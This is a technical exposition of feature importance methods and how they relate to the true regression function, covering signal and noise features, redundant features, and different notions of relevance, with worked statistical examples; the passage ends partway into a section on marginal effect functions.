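# Feature importance and the true regression function: what a fitted model's scores can and cannot tell

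## The true regression function, the fitted model and the importance score

Feature importance methods rank the inputs of a predictive model by how much they matter. For example, a hospital that has trained a model to estimate patients' chances of survival from age, blood tests and medical history can compute an importance score for each input. Engineers use these scores to check how the model works. Scientists usually want to learn whether a blood test is related to survival among patients in general. This is a question about the regression function, which gives the average outcome at each combination of inputs in the population. Scientists can't observe that function directly, so they estimate it by fitting a model to a sample and compute the importance scores from that model.

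### The regression function

Statisticians call the inputs features, written X = (X1, …, Xp). The quantity to be predicted is the outcome, written Y. Each member of a population has feature values and an outcome, and the joint distribution of X and Y gives the probability of any combination of them. The support is the set of combinations of feature values that can occur. For example, some living people are two metres tall and some weigh ten kilograms, but nobody has both that height and that weight, so the pair lies outside the support.

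A predictor is any function g that turns feature values into a guess g(X). A loss function puts a price on each miss, and for numerical outcomes the usual price is the squared error, (Y − g(X))². The risk of a predictor is its expected loss, the average price over the whole population and not just over the cases at hand. Under squared error one function has the lowest risk of all, and it is the regression function:

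f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

In words, f*(x) is the mean outcome among members of the population whose features equal x. To see why no predictor does better, split the miss Y − g(X) into (Y − f*(X)) + (f*(X) − g(X)), square it and take expectations:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − f*(X))²] + 2 E[(Y − f*(X))(f*(X) − g(X))] + E[(f*(X) − g(X))²]

= E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f*(X) − g(X))²]

The middle term is zero because, given X, f*(X) − g(X) is fixed and Y − f*(X) averages to zero. The first remaining term is the variation in outcomes among cases with identical features, which no choice of g can reduce. The second is zero exactly when g(X) equals f*(X) with probability 1.

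The derivation requires no assumption about causes. It holds whether the features cause the outcome, the outcome causes the features, or neither affects the other (Shalizi 2024, *Regression*). But it does depend on the loss. Under absolute error, the best predictor is the conditional median, and under a loss that counts wrong classifications, it is the most probable class (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues 2022, *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*).

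A small example has two features, X1 and X2, both standard normal (mean zero, variance one), with correlation ρ between them. The outcome is

Y = X1 + error

where the error has mean zero and is independent of both features. The regression function is therefore f*(x1, x2) = x1. X2 is absent from it, whatever the value of ρ. X1 is a signal feature, one whose value can change f* while the other features stay fixed, and X2 is a noise feature, one whose value cannot.

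### The fitted model

An analyst has a finite sample of cases and a learning procedure that turns the sample into a function f̂, the fitted model. If the features take only a few distinct values, the procedure can simply average the outcomes within each combination of values. With continuous features, almost no combination occurs twice, so each procedure must fill the gaps between cases by its own rule. Linear regression fits a flat surface to the data. A random forest grows many decision trees on perturbed versions of the sample and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts cases into boxes using yes-or-no questions.

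The decomposition above also applies with f̂ in place of g. Under squared error, the risk of a fitted model exceeds the risk of f* by exactly the mean squared distance between the two functions. Zhao and Williamson (2026) use this identity in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* to connect importance in a model with importance in a population. The identity also means that accuracy on fresh cases is evidence about closeness to f*. This evidence is limited because the analyst sees only the total error and cannot tell how much of it would remain even if the model were f*. A model with a large error may be very close to f* if the outcome varies widely around f*.

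A model that is closer to f* is not necessarily easier to interpret. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. Her linear model uses one feature, the grade in Portuguese, and has a coefficient of 0.77, which she can read as the expected difference in mathematics grade for each extra point in Portuguese. Its mean squared error on test cases is 16.0. A three-layer neural network that uses all the available features reduces the error to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about pupils. Whatever the network has captured about them is in the function as a whole, so she needs an external procedure to extract it.

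### Importance scores

An importance score is a rule that takes a model and data and returns one number per feature. The main families differ in how they remove a feature's information. Permutation importance measures how much the model's loss rises when the analyst shuffles one feature's values across the data. Conditional permutation importance instead draws new values from the feature's distribution given the other features, which keeps the combinations realistic. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, compares the model with one fitted by the same procedure without the feature. Shapley importance uses a rule from cooperative game theory to credit each feature with its contribution to predictive value, averaged over all orders in which features can be added. Mean decrease in impurity, or MDI, applies only to decision trees and forests, and totals the reduction in squared error at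 the splits that use the feature.

The same calculation can measure importance for different targets. In *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for computing these scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three targets: one particular fitted model, the learning procedure that would yield a somewhat different model from each new sample, and the best possible predictor in the population. An analyst interested in the best possible predictor has to approximate it with the strongest model available. Zhao and Williamson call importance in a fitted model extrinsic and importance in the population intrinsic, and they consider both legitimate goals. Problems arise when a reader mistakes one kind of score for the other.

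### Breiman's two cultures

The practice of reading such scores as findings about nature owes much to Breiman's (2001) essay *Statistical Modeling*. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that receives features and produces outcomes. An analyst may want to predict future outcomes, or to learn how the box associates them with the features. Breiman argued that statisticians pursued these goals in two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture assume a particular random mechanism inside the box, such as a linear equation with normal errors, estimate its parameters and draw their conclusions from those. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown, search for a function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman estimated, without citing a survey, that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second. In a comment printed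 with the essay, Bradley Efron replied that the second culture was much larger than that, at least around Stanford.

Breiman claimed that a more accurate model, even an opaque one, also gives more reliable information about which features matter. His main example was a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features. Predicting that every patient survives is wrong in 20.6% of cases. Logistic regression, the standard data model for such outcomes, was wrong in 17.4%, and its standardized coefficients identified features 7 and 11 as important. When Breiman refitted it with only those two features, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest was wrong in 12.3% of cases, and permutation importance identified features 12 and 17. The forest's error was 14.3% with either feature alone and no lower with both.

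The example is a good argument against trusting the coefficients of a model that barely predicts, but weaker evidence of which variables matter. The gap in accuracy between the forest and the logistic regression is about eight patients out of 155. Features 12 and 17 are also highly correlated, so either could substitute for the other, and the forest gave both a high score. The scores cannot show whether the regression function depends on one of them or both. Efron asked in what sense any of these variables was important, and Breiman conceded in the rejoinder that the question had been a puzzle "on and off for quite a while" and that importance still lacked a satisfactory theoretical definition.

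Another commentator, David Cox, objected that much prediction in science concerns conditions unlike those behind the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of a cut in medical X-rays. Such predictions are uncertain without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about these cases but did not think they justified using data models everywhere. A later reply, *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), questions the division between the two cultures. It argues that the equation Y = f(X) + error is already a data model, and that Breiman conflated data models with parametric models, which fix the shape of f in advance. If that is right, members of both cultures who use squared error are estimating the same f* but differ in how much they assume about its shape.

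Practice has since moved toward Breiman's position. According to *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018), articles in leading journals commonly built a predictive model and then drew scientific conclusions from an ad hoc interpretation of it. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) examined 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 and found that predictive techniques were displacing inference-oriented ones in the health and social sciences, where researchers had traditionally put interpretability first. They classified techniques rather than purposes, treating linear and logistic regression as inference and neural networks and boosting as prediction. The typical user of importance scores, such as a biologist who fits a boosted model to learn which genes matter, is therefore counted under prediction.

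### From the world to the score

Breiman had warned the users of data models that their conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". The warning applies equally to a forest. A score lies at the end of a chain:

world → joint distribution → f* → f̂ → score

Something can go missing at every arrow.

The joint distribution does not determine the causal structure that produced it. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same observed relationships, and that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Nineteenth-century physicians who blamed disease on bad air were right that foul surroundings predicted illness. If the features had included odour but not exposure to microbes, even a perfect estimate of f* would have depended on odour. f* is always the regression function for a particular set of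 measured features in a particular population, and it can change when a feature is added.

The regression function f* keeps only the average outcome for each feature combination and discards the rest of the distribution. If a drug leaves mean blood pressure unchanged but makes it far more variable, the regression function is flat even though drug and blood pressure are dependent. Shalizi warns against inferring independence from a constant regression function. The function also does not show how common each feature combination is, and it is undefined outside the support, where there are no cases to average.

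Scores computed from f̂ instead of f* also depend on the sample and the learning procedure. Shalizi simulates twenty observations from a function with a small, rapid ripple, 1 + 0.01 sin(100x), with noise of standard deviation 0.5. A constant predicts new cases slightly better than a fitted curve of the correct form, with a typical error of 0.54 against 0.55. The constant ignores x, so its permutation importance for x would be zero even though the regression function depends on x. Often, several models also fit the same sample about equally well. Breiman noted that 30 features allow about 140,000 linear regressions with five features each, many of them with nearly the same error and each with a different list of important features. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Outside the support, the learning procedure alone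 determines the values of f̂. Permutation importance can depend on these values because a plain shuffle can create feature combinations outside the support.

The last step, from fitted model to importance score, reduces a whole function to one number per feature, and the information kept depends on the scoring rule. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, computed permutation importance and LOCO for the same forest, fitted to bicycle-rental data, and got different rankings. Both calculations can be correct, because the two rules may correspond to different questions. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat importance as a family of such questions, each with its own definition of an irrelevant feature. The score is also uncertain because the analyst computes it from finite data. Freiesleben and colleagues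 call this part of the uncertainty estimation error and distinguish it from model error, which comes from describing f̂ instead of the best predictor. In their analysis of how pupils' expected mathematics grade varies with their Portuguese grade, most of the uncertainty was model error. An interval that holds the fitted model fixed and reflects only the finite evaluation data would have omitted model error.

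## Signal features and noise features

In the running example, Y = X1 + error, the regression function f* depends on X1 and not on X2. This is easy to see because the formula for f* is short and the two features can vary separately. It is harder to say which features f* depends on when two features are copies of each other, or when the same function can be written with formulas that mention different features. The answer can also change when a researcher adds or drops a measured feature.

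### The definition

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, compare pairs of points that differ in a single feature. Let Ω be the domain of f*, which is the set of feature combinations that can occur. Feature j is a signal feature if Ω contains two points x and x′ with

x_k = x′_k for every k ≠ j, x_j ≠ x′_j, and f*(x) ≠ f*(x′).

If Ω contains no such pair, the feature is a noise feature, so a single pair is enough to make it a signal feature. Both labels depend only on the average outcome, so a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome is a noise feature.

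For a linear function f*(x) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βpxp whose domain includes every combination of real numbers, changing x_j by t changes f* by βj·t. Feature j is therefore signal exactly when βj is not zero.

In the exclusive-or function, XOR, two independent features, X1 and X2, each equal 0 or 1 with probability one half, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Changing X1 from 0 to 1 while X2 stays at 0 changes f* from 0 to 1, so X1 is signal. By the same argument, so is X2. Yet neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, because half the cases have outcome 1 whether that feature is 0 or 1. Fröhlich and colleagues attribute this to the shape of f*, since the features are uncorrelated.

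The idea of comparing pairs is older. *Relevant Attributes in Formal Contexts* (2018) restates a definition by Blum and Langley, under which a feature is relevant if two examples differ only in that feature and have different labels. This works when the features determine the label. When outcomes are partly random, two patients who differ only in an irrelevant feature can have different outcomes by chance, so the definition would count that feature as relevant. Comparing values of f* avoids this problem because f* averages over the chance variation.

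### Structural importance

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, ran simulations to test how well importance scores recover the true importance of features. One of their definitions of true importance, structural importance, is based on whether f*(X) can be computed without a feature. Feature j has structural importance 1 if no function of the other features equals f*(X) with probability 1. Otherwise its structural importance is 0.

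This is nearly the same idea as the signal label. Let x₋j be the values of all features except j, and suppose that feature j is noise. Then all possible points with the same x₋j have the same value of f*. Call that value g(x₋j). The function g does not use feature j and equals f* at every possible point, so the structural importance of j is 0. Conversely, if some function g(x₋j) equals f* at every possible point, then any two possible points that differ only in feature j have the same f*, so j is noise. The two definitions agree for features with finitely many values. They can disagree for continuous features, where "at every possible point" is a stronger condition than "with probability 1".

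Both definitions ignore feature combinations that cannot occur. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure only at doses above 100 milligrams, and doctors in some country never prescribe more than 50. Dose is then a noise feature for blood pressure in that country's patients, but may be a signal feature elsewhere. In that country's population, f* is undefined at the higher doses, so the drug's effect at those doses cannot make f* depend on dose.

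The distinction between signal and noise features can determine which features should score zero. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) proposes as an axiom that a feature's importance should be zero if and only if f* is not a function of that feature. But when features are redundant, it is unclear what "a function of that feature" means.

### Redundant features

Suppose that X2 = X1 exactly, as when a data set contains the same measurement twice. All possible points then lie on the diagonal, so no two of them differ in only one coordinate. Since there is no pair to compare, both features are noise, even though f* = x1 varies from case to case as much as before. Both are also noise under structural importance, because f* can be written as a function of X1 alone or of X2 alone.

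Each label is correct on its own, since an analyst can drop either feature and lose nothing. Combining the two labels to justify dropping both features would be a mistake.

We cannot read the answer off the formula for f*, because f* has many formulas here. Three of them are x1, x2 and ½x1 + ½x2. At (3, 3), which is a possible point, all three equal 3. At (2, 0) they equal 2, 0 and 1, but no member of the population has those feature values, so no sample of any size could show which formula is right. Infinitely many other formulas also fit, including 1000x1 − 999x2 and x1 + (x1 − x2)². Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the distribution of the data does not determine it. The values of f* on the diagonal are identifiable, but the division of its variation between X1 and X2 is not.

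Raskutti and colleagues use these formulas to separate two ideas of irrelevance. One concerns how a given prediction function behaves over all combinations of feature values, including impossible ones. By that standard, X1 is irrelevant to the formula x2 but relevant to ½x1 + ½x2. It is reasonable to apply this standard to a fitted model, which is a particular formula that a computer can evaluate anywhere. The standard cannot settle whether X1 is relevant to f*, because the population does not determine which formula to use for f*.

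Redundancy can also be one-way, with one feature determining another but not the reverse. Let X1 be standard normal and X2 = X1². No two possible points differ only in X2, because X1 determines X2, so X2 is noise whatever f* is. But the points (a, a²) and (−a, a²) differ only in X1, so X1 is signal if f* takes different values at such a pair. If f* = x1, the values are a and −a, so X1 is signal. If f* = x1², both values are a², so X1 is noise as well, and again f* varies although no feature is signal.

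Whether a feature is noise also depends on the range of X1. If X1 takes only positive values, the point (−a, a²) does not occur, so X2 determines X1 by X1 = √X2. Both features are then noise, even for f* = x1.

| Relationship | f* | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 = X1 | x1 | noise | noise |
| X2 = X1² | x1 | signal | noise |
| X2 = X1² | x1² | noise | noise |
| X2 = X1², X1 > 0 | x1 | noise | noise |

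These labels assume that the analyst may use any function of the features. Raskutti and colleagues consider the third case, with X1 uniform between −1 and 1, and allow only linear predictors. A linear predictor that uses X2 is exact, but no linear function of X1 alone can represent the curve. Linear models therefore need X2, even though f* can be written without it.

Three or more features can be jointly redundant even when no two are copies of each other. In an example from *Panning for Gold* (2016), a paper on selecting variables, X1 and X2 are independent normal variables, X3 = X1 − X2, and the mean outcome is x1 + x2. This mean also equals both 2x1 − x3 and 2x2 + x3. Any two of the features are enough to compute it, so none is necessary and all three are noise. The paper's criterion, conditional independence, gives the same labels here.

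*Panning for Gold* treats such cases as pathological because any random variation added to X3, however small, makes X1 and X2 signal and X3 noise. This settles the definition but is less helpful for analyzing data. Suppose X1 and X2 have variance 1 and the added variation has standard deviation 0.1. An analyst without X1 can still estimate it with a small error by adding X2 and X3. The best prediction without X1 then has a mean squared error only about 0.01 higher than the best prediction with it, while the random error in the outcome has variance 1. The analyst would need a large sample to notice any difference, even though the added variation has completely changed the labels.

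Exact redundancy is also common, because analysts often create it themselves. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, point to the usual way of coding categories. A colour with four values becomes four indicators, exactly one of which equals 1. Changing a single indicator would leave an object with no colour or with two, so every indicator is noise, even if colour completely determines the outcome.

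Many analysts drop one indicator, which removes the redundancy but makes the signal and noise labels depend on which one they drop. Suppose the mean outcome is 1 for red and green objects and 5 for blue and yellow ones. If the analyst drops the indicator for yellow, each remaining indicator compares its colour with yellow, so red and green are signal and blue is noise. If the analyst drops red instead, blue and yellow are signal and green is noise.

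### Groups of features

One solution is to apply the definition to groups of features. A group is signal if two possible points have different values of f* but agree on every feature outside the group. Otherwise it is noise, which means that some function of the remaining features equals f* at every possible point. When X2 = X1 and f* = x1, the group {X1, X2} is signal although neither feature is signal on its own. The four colour indicators are likewise signal as a group whenever the mean outcome differs between colours.

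John and colleagues constructed an example where classifying features in groups shows a difference that classifying them individually misses. It has five features with values 0 or 1, where X4 is always the opposite of X2 and X5 is always the opposite of X3. The outcome is the XOR of X1 and X2. Individually, X1 is signal and the other four features are noise, even though X2 and X4 carry information that the outcome depends on, while X3 and X5 have nothing to do with it. As a group, {X2, X4} is signal, while {X3, X5} is still noise.

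They solved this by distinguishing two degrees of relevance. A strongly relevant feature is one whose removal loses information even when all the others are present. A weakly relevant feature is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of features. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. A data set can have many weakly relevant features. Madelon, an artificial data set from a 2003 feature-selection contest, has five basic coordinates, fifteen linear combinations of them and several hundred irrelevant features. According to *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011), all twenty informative features are weakly relevant.

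A drawback of weak relevance is that it also covers proxies. In the running example with correlation ρ = 0.9, X2 is weakly relevant because it helps to predict Y when X1 is missing. An exact copy of X1 is also weakly relevant, although it could replace X1 completely and X2 could not. The two cases can be distinguished by their smallest signal groups, those that contain no smaller signal group. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, the smallest signal group is {X1, X2}, but if X2 is an imperfect proxy, it is {X1} alone, and X2 belongs to none. The restriction to smallest groups is needed because any group that contains a signal group is itself signal, and the group of all features is signal whenever f* varies.

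Redundancy causes the trouble, but removing redundant features first and then labeling the rest one by one does not guarantee that the labels make sense. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others. If the assumption fails, the paper suggests filtering out repeated features or choosing one representative from each group. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example in which the labels fail to make sense even without copies.

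In Peters's example, X1 lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. X2 equals X1 plus a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, so neither feature is a function of the other. The mean outcome is 10 when X2 is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below −0.5. The possible points form two separate clusters, one with both features positive, where f* is 10, and one with both negative, where f* is 0. Two possible points that differ in only one feature have the same f*, because the other feature has the same sign at both and so they belong to the same cluster. Both features are therefore noise, even though f* differs between the clusters.

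Real populations can have this structure. If a data set contains two bird species that don't overlap in weight or wing length, either measurement identifies the species. If the average of an outcome depends only on species, both measurements are then noise, even though they vary separately within each species.

Peters also worked out when this cannot happen. If the features have a continuous joint density and lines parallel to the axes can connect all the pieces of its support, two features that are each safe to remove separately are also safe to remove together. The theorem is about conditional independence, but the reasoning carries over to f*. A step parallel to an axis changes one feature. If both features are noise, no such step within the support changes f*, so f* has the same value at any two points that a series of these steps can connect. No such series connects the two clusters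 in the example. In the extreme case of an exact copy, no step is possible.

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to explore groups of features that are correlated but not identical. The analyst computes the LOCO importance of one feature, adds the remaining feature most correlated with it, computes the importance of the pair, and continues until the group contains every feature. In the population, this importance never falls as the group grows. A large rise when a feature joins suggests that it and the features already in the group had been substituting for each other, although the rise may also mean that the new feature is important by itself.

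However, they disagree that an exact copy has zero importance. They would say instead that the importance of X1 is not identified when the other features duplicate it perfectly, though they acknowledge that which answer is correct is "a matter of opinion".

The right label for redundant features depends on whether an experiment could separate them. No experiment could change a temperature in Celsius without changing the same temperature in Fahrenheit, so there is no further fact about which of them matters, and the group label is a complete description. If the features are two drugs that doctors always prescribe together, a trial could give patients only one of them. One drug may produce the whole effect, so calling both noise would wrongly suggest that the question was closed, and "not identified" is the better label. It refers here to the effect of a drug, which the observational data do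 not identify because f* in the existing population has no values for patients who take only one.

### Continuous features

With continuous features, the pairwise definition can make a feature signal because of one arbitrary value of f*. The distribution of the data determines f* only up to sets of probability zero, and any single point has probability zero. In the running example with ρ strictly between −1 and 1, the function that equals x1 everywhere except at (0, 0), where it equals 5, has the same risk as x1 and is an equally valid version of E[Y | X]. But it equals 5 at (0, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), which differ only in X2, so the pairwise definition would make X2 signal.

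The usual solution is to use the continuous version of f*, if there is one. Two continuous functions that are equal with probability 1 are equal everywhere on the support, the set of points whose every neighborhood has positive probability, so f* has at most one continuous version there. In this example, it is x1. Structural importance does not need this step, because a change at a single point cannot affect what holds with probability 1. If the domain is an open region where the features have positive density everywhere, the pairwise definition applied to a continuous f* always agrees with structural importance.

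Some regression functions have no continuous version. For example, if patients receive a treatment exactly when their blood pressure exceeds 140, their average outcome may jump at that value. Structural importance still applies, because no function of the other features reproduces the jump unless those features also determine which side of 140 a patient is on.

A test based on slopes would be less reliable. Raskutti and colleagues link conditional independence to a partial derivative that is zero almost everywhere, but only for functions that are absolutely continuous in the feature, which rules out jumps. Without that condition, the test would wrongly classify a function that jumps at 140 and is flat on both sides as independent of blood pressure, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

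### Dependence on the measured features

Signal status also depends on which other features the researcher has measured. In the running example with both features, f*(x1, x2) = x1 and X2 is noise. Suppose that the researcher never measured X1. The regression function is now the average outcome at each value of X2. Since the error has mean zero and is independent of X2,

E[Y | X2] = E[X1 | X2] = ρX2

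The last step holds because, for standard normal features with correlation ρ, X1 equals ρX2 plus a mean-zero term independent of X2. X2 is now a signal feature unless ρ = 0. Both labels are correct because they refer to different regression functions.

An example from Fröhlich and colleagues shows the same change with two binary features, X1 and X2. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two agree in 80% of cases, and f* equals x1. X2 is therefore noise when both features are available. Without X1, the average outcome is 0.2 when X2 = 0 and 0.8 when X2 = 1, so X2 becomes a signal feature.

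Dropping a feature can also turn signal into noise. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen consider independent standard normal features Z and W, a proxy Q that has correlation ρ with Z and is independent of W, and the outcome Y = ZW + error. The table gives the regression function for different sets of measured features, assuming ρ is not 0, 1 or −1.

| Measured features | Regression function | Signal features |
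|---|---|---|
| Z, W, Q | zw | Z and W |
| W, Q | ρqw | W and Q |
| Z, Q | 0 | none |
| Q | 0 | none |

The proxy Q becomes signal if the researcher does not measure Z. Z is signal when the researcher also measures W but noise otherwise, because W is positive as often as negative and its effects on the average cancel out. Likewise, a suppressor can be noise by itself and become signal once the researcher measures the feature whose irrelevant variation it removes.

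In the extreme case, an identifying number can make every other feature noise. John and colleagues warn that a search for the smallest sufficient set of features might choose a patient's social security number, which no model could use to predict a new patient's outcome. In a fixed population of patients, the number determines each patient's age, blood tests and medical history. If it is among the features, f* is a function of the number alone, so all of these are noise. Many of them could become signal if the number were removed.

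The statement "Blood pressure is a signal feature" is therefore incomplete without a population and a list of the other features. When two studies of the same disease disagree about a feature, the reason may be that one measured something the other did not.

### Size, form and direction

The signal label doesn't measure how much a feature matters. If f*(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.001x2 with independent standard normal features, both are signal, but leaving X2 out of the best predictor raises its mean squared error by only one millionth. In Shalizi's ripple example, x is also a signal feature, even though ignoring it gave slightly better predictions. A noise feature can still be a good predictor. If ρ = 0.99 in the running example, X2 is noise but by itself accounts for 98% of the variance of f*.

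For this reason, a finite sample can't in general separate the weakest signal features from noise. In their simulations, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen know how many features have structural importance 1, so they can select that many top-scoring features and check whether they are the right ones. A scientist with real data doesn't know this number and has to decide where in the ranking to stop.

The label "signal" also does not indicate how f* depends on the feature. f* may rise steadily with the feature, follow a U-shape, or change with it only in a rare subgroup. Sometimes the relationship has no overall direction. In the XOR example, changing X1 from 0 to 1 raises f* from 0 to 1 when X2 = 0 and lowers it from 1 to 0 when X2 = 1.

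## Marginal, conditional, predictive and causal relevance

A feature is signal if the average outcome can change with it while the other features stay fixed. People who ask whether a feature matters often mean something else. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor has measured several biomarkers and wants to know which are associated with a disease and which are needed for the best possible prediction. The doctor might also ask whether a drug that lowers a biomarker would prevent the disease. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same biomarker, and any of them can differ from its signal status.

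### Four notions of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues make such questions precise by stating, for each one, what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. As before, X₋j means all the features except X_j. Four of their definitions are:

- Marginal independence: ignoring the other features, Y has the same distribution at every value of X_j.
- Conditional independence: among cases with the same X₋j, Y has the same distribution at every value of X_j.
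- No loss of optimal risk: the best predictor that uses only X₋j has the same risk as the best predictor that uses every feature.
- No effect of an intervention: Y would have the same distribution whatever value someone gave to X_j.

The fourth definition uses notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | do(X_j = x)) is the distribution Y would have if someone set X_j to x throughout the population and let everything that depends on X_j respond. It can differ from P(Y | X_j = x), the distribution of Y among the cases that already have X_j = x.

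The joint distribution of features and outcome determines marginal and conditional relevance. It also determines predictive relevance once the analyst has chosen a loss and a class of allowed predictors. It does not determine causal relevance, which depends on the data-generating process.

### What squared error can detect

Under squared error, and with any function allowed as a predictor, losing no optimal risk is nearly the same as being a noise feature. The best predictor without X_j is E[Y | X₋j], which is also the average of f*(X) among cases that share the same X₋j. Its risk exceeds the risk of f* by the mean squared distance between the two functions:

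rise in optimal risk = E[(f*(X) − E[f*(X) | X₋j])²]

Removing a feature leaves the optimal risk unchanged exactly when f*(X) equals some function of the other features with probability 1, which is the definition of structural importance 0. In the running example, Y = X1 + error with ρ = 0.9, removing X1 raises the optimal risk by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, while removing X2 does not change it.

Statisticians call this conditional mean independence. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* that it is weaker than conditional independence, which requires the whole distribution of Y, not only its mean, to stay the same.

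The two conditions differ when a feature changes only the spread of the outcome. Let X1 be standard normal, let X2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of X1, and let Y be normal with mean X1 and a standard deviation of 1 when X2 = 0 and 3 when X2 = 1. Then f* = x1, so X2 is noise with respect to f*. The optimal squared error is the average of the two variances, (1 + 9)/2 = 5, with or without X2. But the probability that Y exceeds X1 by more than 3 is about 0.1% when X2 = 0 and 16% when X2 = 1, so X2 matters in applications that depend on the risk of extreme outcomes, such as designing flood defences.

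Squared error misses this because an analyst can reduce the risk only by moving the prediction closer to the mean outcome. Knowing that the variance is 9 rather than 1 is no reason to change the prediction.

Ewald and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the variance of Y is a standard normal feature. This is impossible as stated because the variance would be negative half the time, but the example works if the variance is instead a positive function of the feature.

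To detect X2, the analyst needs models that predict a whole distribution and a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the model reports the true distribution. One example is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under such a rule, removing X_j leaves the optimal risk unchanged if and only if X_j is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other features. The result assumes that the class of models contains the true conditional distribution and, if X_j adds nothing to it, a version that does not use X_j.

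The richness condition matters for squared error too. Let X be standard normal and Y = X² + error. X is uncorrelated with X², so the best linear predictor is a constant, and an analyst who allows only linear predictors loses nothing by dropping X. If all functions are allowed, dropping X raises the optimal risk by 2, the variance of X². A restricted class can also make an irrelevant feature look relevant, as when a linear model predicts better with the noise feature X2 = X1².

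Some losses detect even less than squared error does. Suppose a binary feature X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome equals 1 with probability 0.6 when X = 0 and 0.9 when X = 1. X is a signal feature, but 1 is the more probable class in both groups, so the best classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong 25% of the time, with or without X. Under squared error, however, dropping X raises the optimal risk from 0.165 to 0.1875.

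### When the mean fixes the distribution

In several common settings, the average outcome determines the whole distribution, so a feature is noise exactly when it is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other features. With a binary outcome coded 0 and 1, f*(x) is the probability that Y = 1, which fully specifies the distribution. *Testing for Conditional Independence in Binary Single-Index Models* (2025) relies on this equivalence. The equivalence also holds if Y = f*(X) + error and the error is independent of all the features, because the distribution of Y then depends on the features only through f*(X). Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove the equivalence for both settings. In the flood example the error depends on X2, so the second setting does not apply.

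Reyero Lobo and colleagues use this result to support their proposal that importance should be zero exactly when the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman had wanted it to be zero exactly when f* is not a function of the feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also give the practical reason that many tests of conditional independence exist, while they knew of none designed for Verdinelli and Wasserman's condition.

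Lundborg and colleagues constructed such a test, and *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) offers another. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) traces the idea back at least to a 2001 test of whether a regression function can do without particular predictors, though it agrees that the problem has had much less attention than conditional independence. Conditional independence implies conditional mean independence, so evidence against conditional mean independence is also evidence against conditional independence. The reverse does not hold, because a scientist who rejects conditional independence may have found a feature like X2 in the flood example, which is not a signal feature.

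### Association without signal, and signal without association

A proxy such as X2 in the running example is marginally associated with the outcome but conditionally independent of it given X1. Among cases with the same X1, the outcome has the same distribution at every value of X2.

XOR with two fair coin flips is the opposite case. Each flip is marginally independent of the outcome but not conditionally independent of it given the other flip. Raskutti and colleagues also give an incorrect example of marginal without conditional independence, in which Y = X1 and X2 is X1 with its value flipped at random half the time. X1 determines Y, so X2 is also conditionally independent of Y given X1.

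If X_j is independent of all the other features taken together, then conditional independence of Y and X_j given those features implies marginal independence. The distribution of Y at a given value of X_j is a mixture of its distributions at each value of X₋j. Under conditional independence, those distributions are the same at every value of X_j, and because the features are independent, so are the mixture weights. For a proxy, the weights change, because cases with a high X2 tend to have a high X1. The converse fails for XOR, where the features are independent and neither has a marginal association with Y, but Y still depends on each feature given the other.

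The marginal independence in XOR also depends on the second flip being fair. If that flip is 1 with probability 0.6, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 when X1 = 0 and 0.4 when X1 = 1. The regression function has not changed, but X1 is now marginally associated with the outcome.

Published methods sometimes mix these notions. In *When Features Beat Noise*, Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) aim to test whether each feature is marginally independent of the outcome. Their procedure adds artificial random features, repeatedly fits a model to all the features together, and keeps the real features whose importance consistently exceeds the highest importance of an artificial one. A model that has learned XOR would give both flips high importance, although neither is marginally associated with the outcome. Conversely, in the running example, a model that relies on X1 alone would give X2 no importance,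 although X2 is strongly associated with the outcome. The procedure may select useful features, but selection is not evidence of marginal dependence in particular.

### Marginal association and marginal effect

Two functions of a single feature describe how its relationship with the average outcome changes when the other features vary along with it. Fröhlich and colleagues define the marginal association function as

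a_j(x) = E[f*(X) | X_j = x]

and the marginal effect function as

e_j(x) = E[f*(x, X₋j)], with X₋j drawn from its own distribution.

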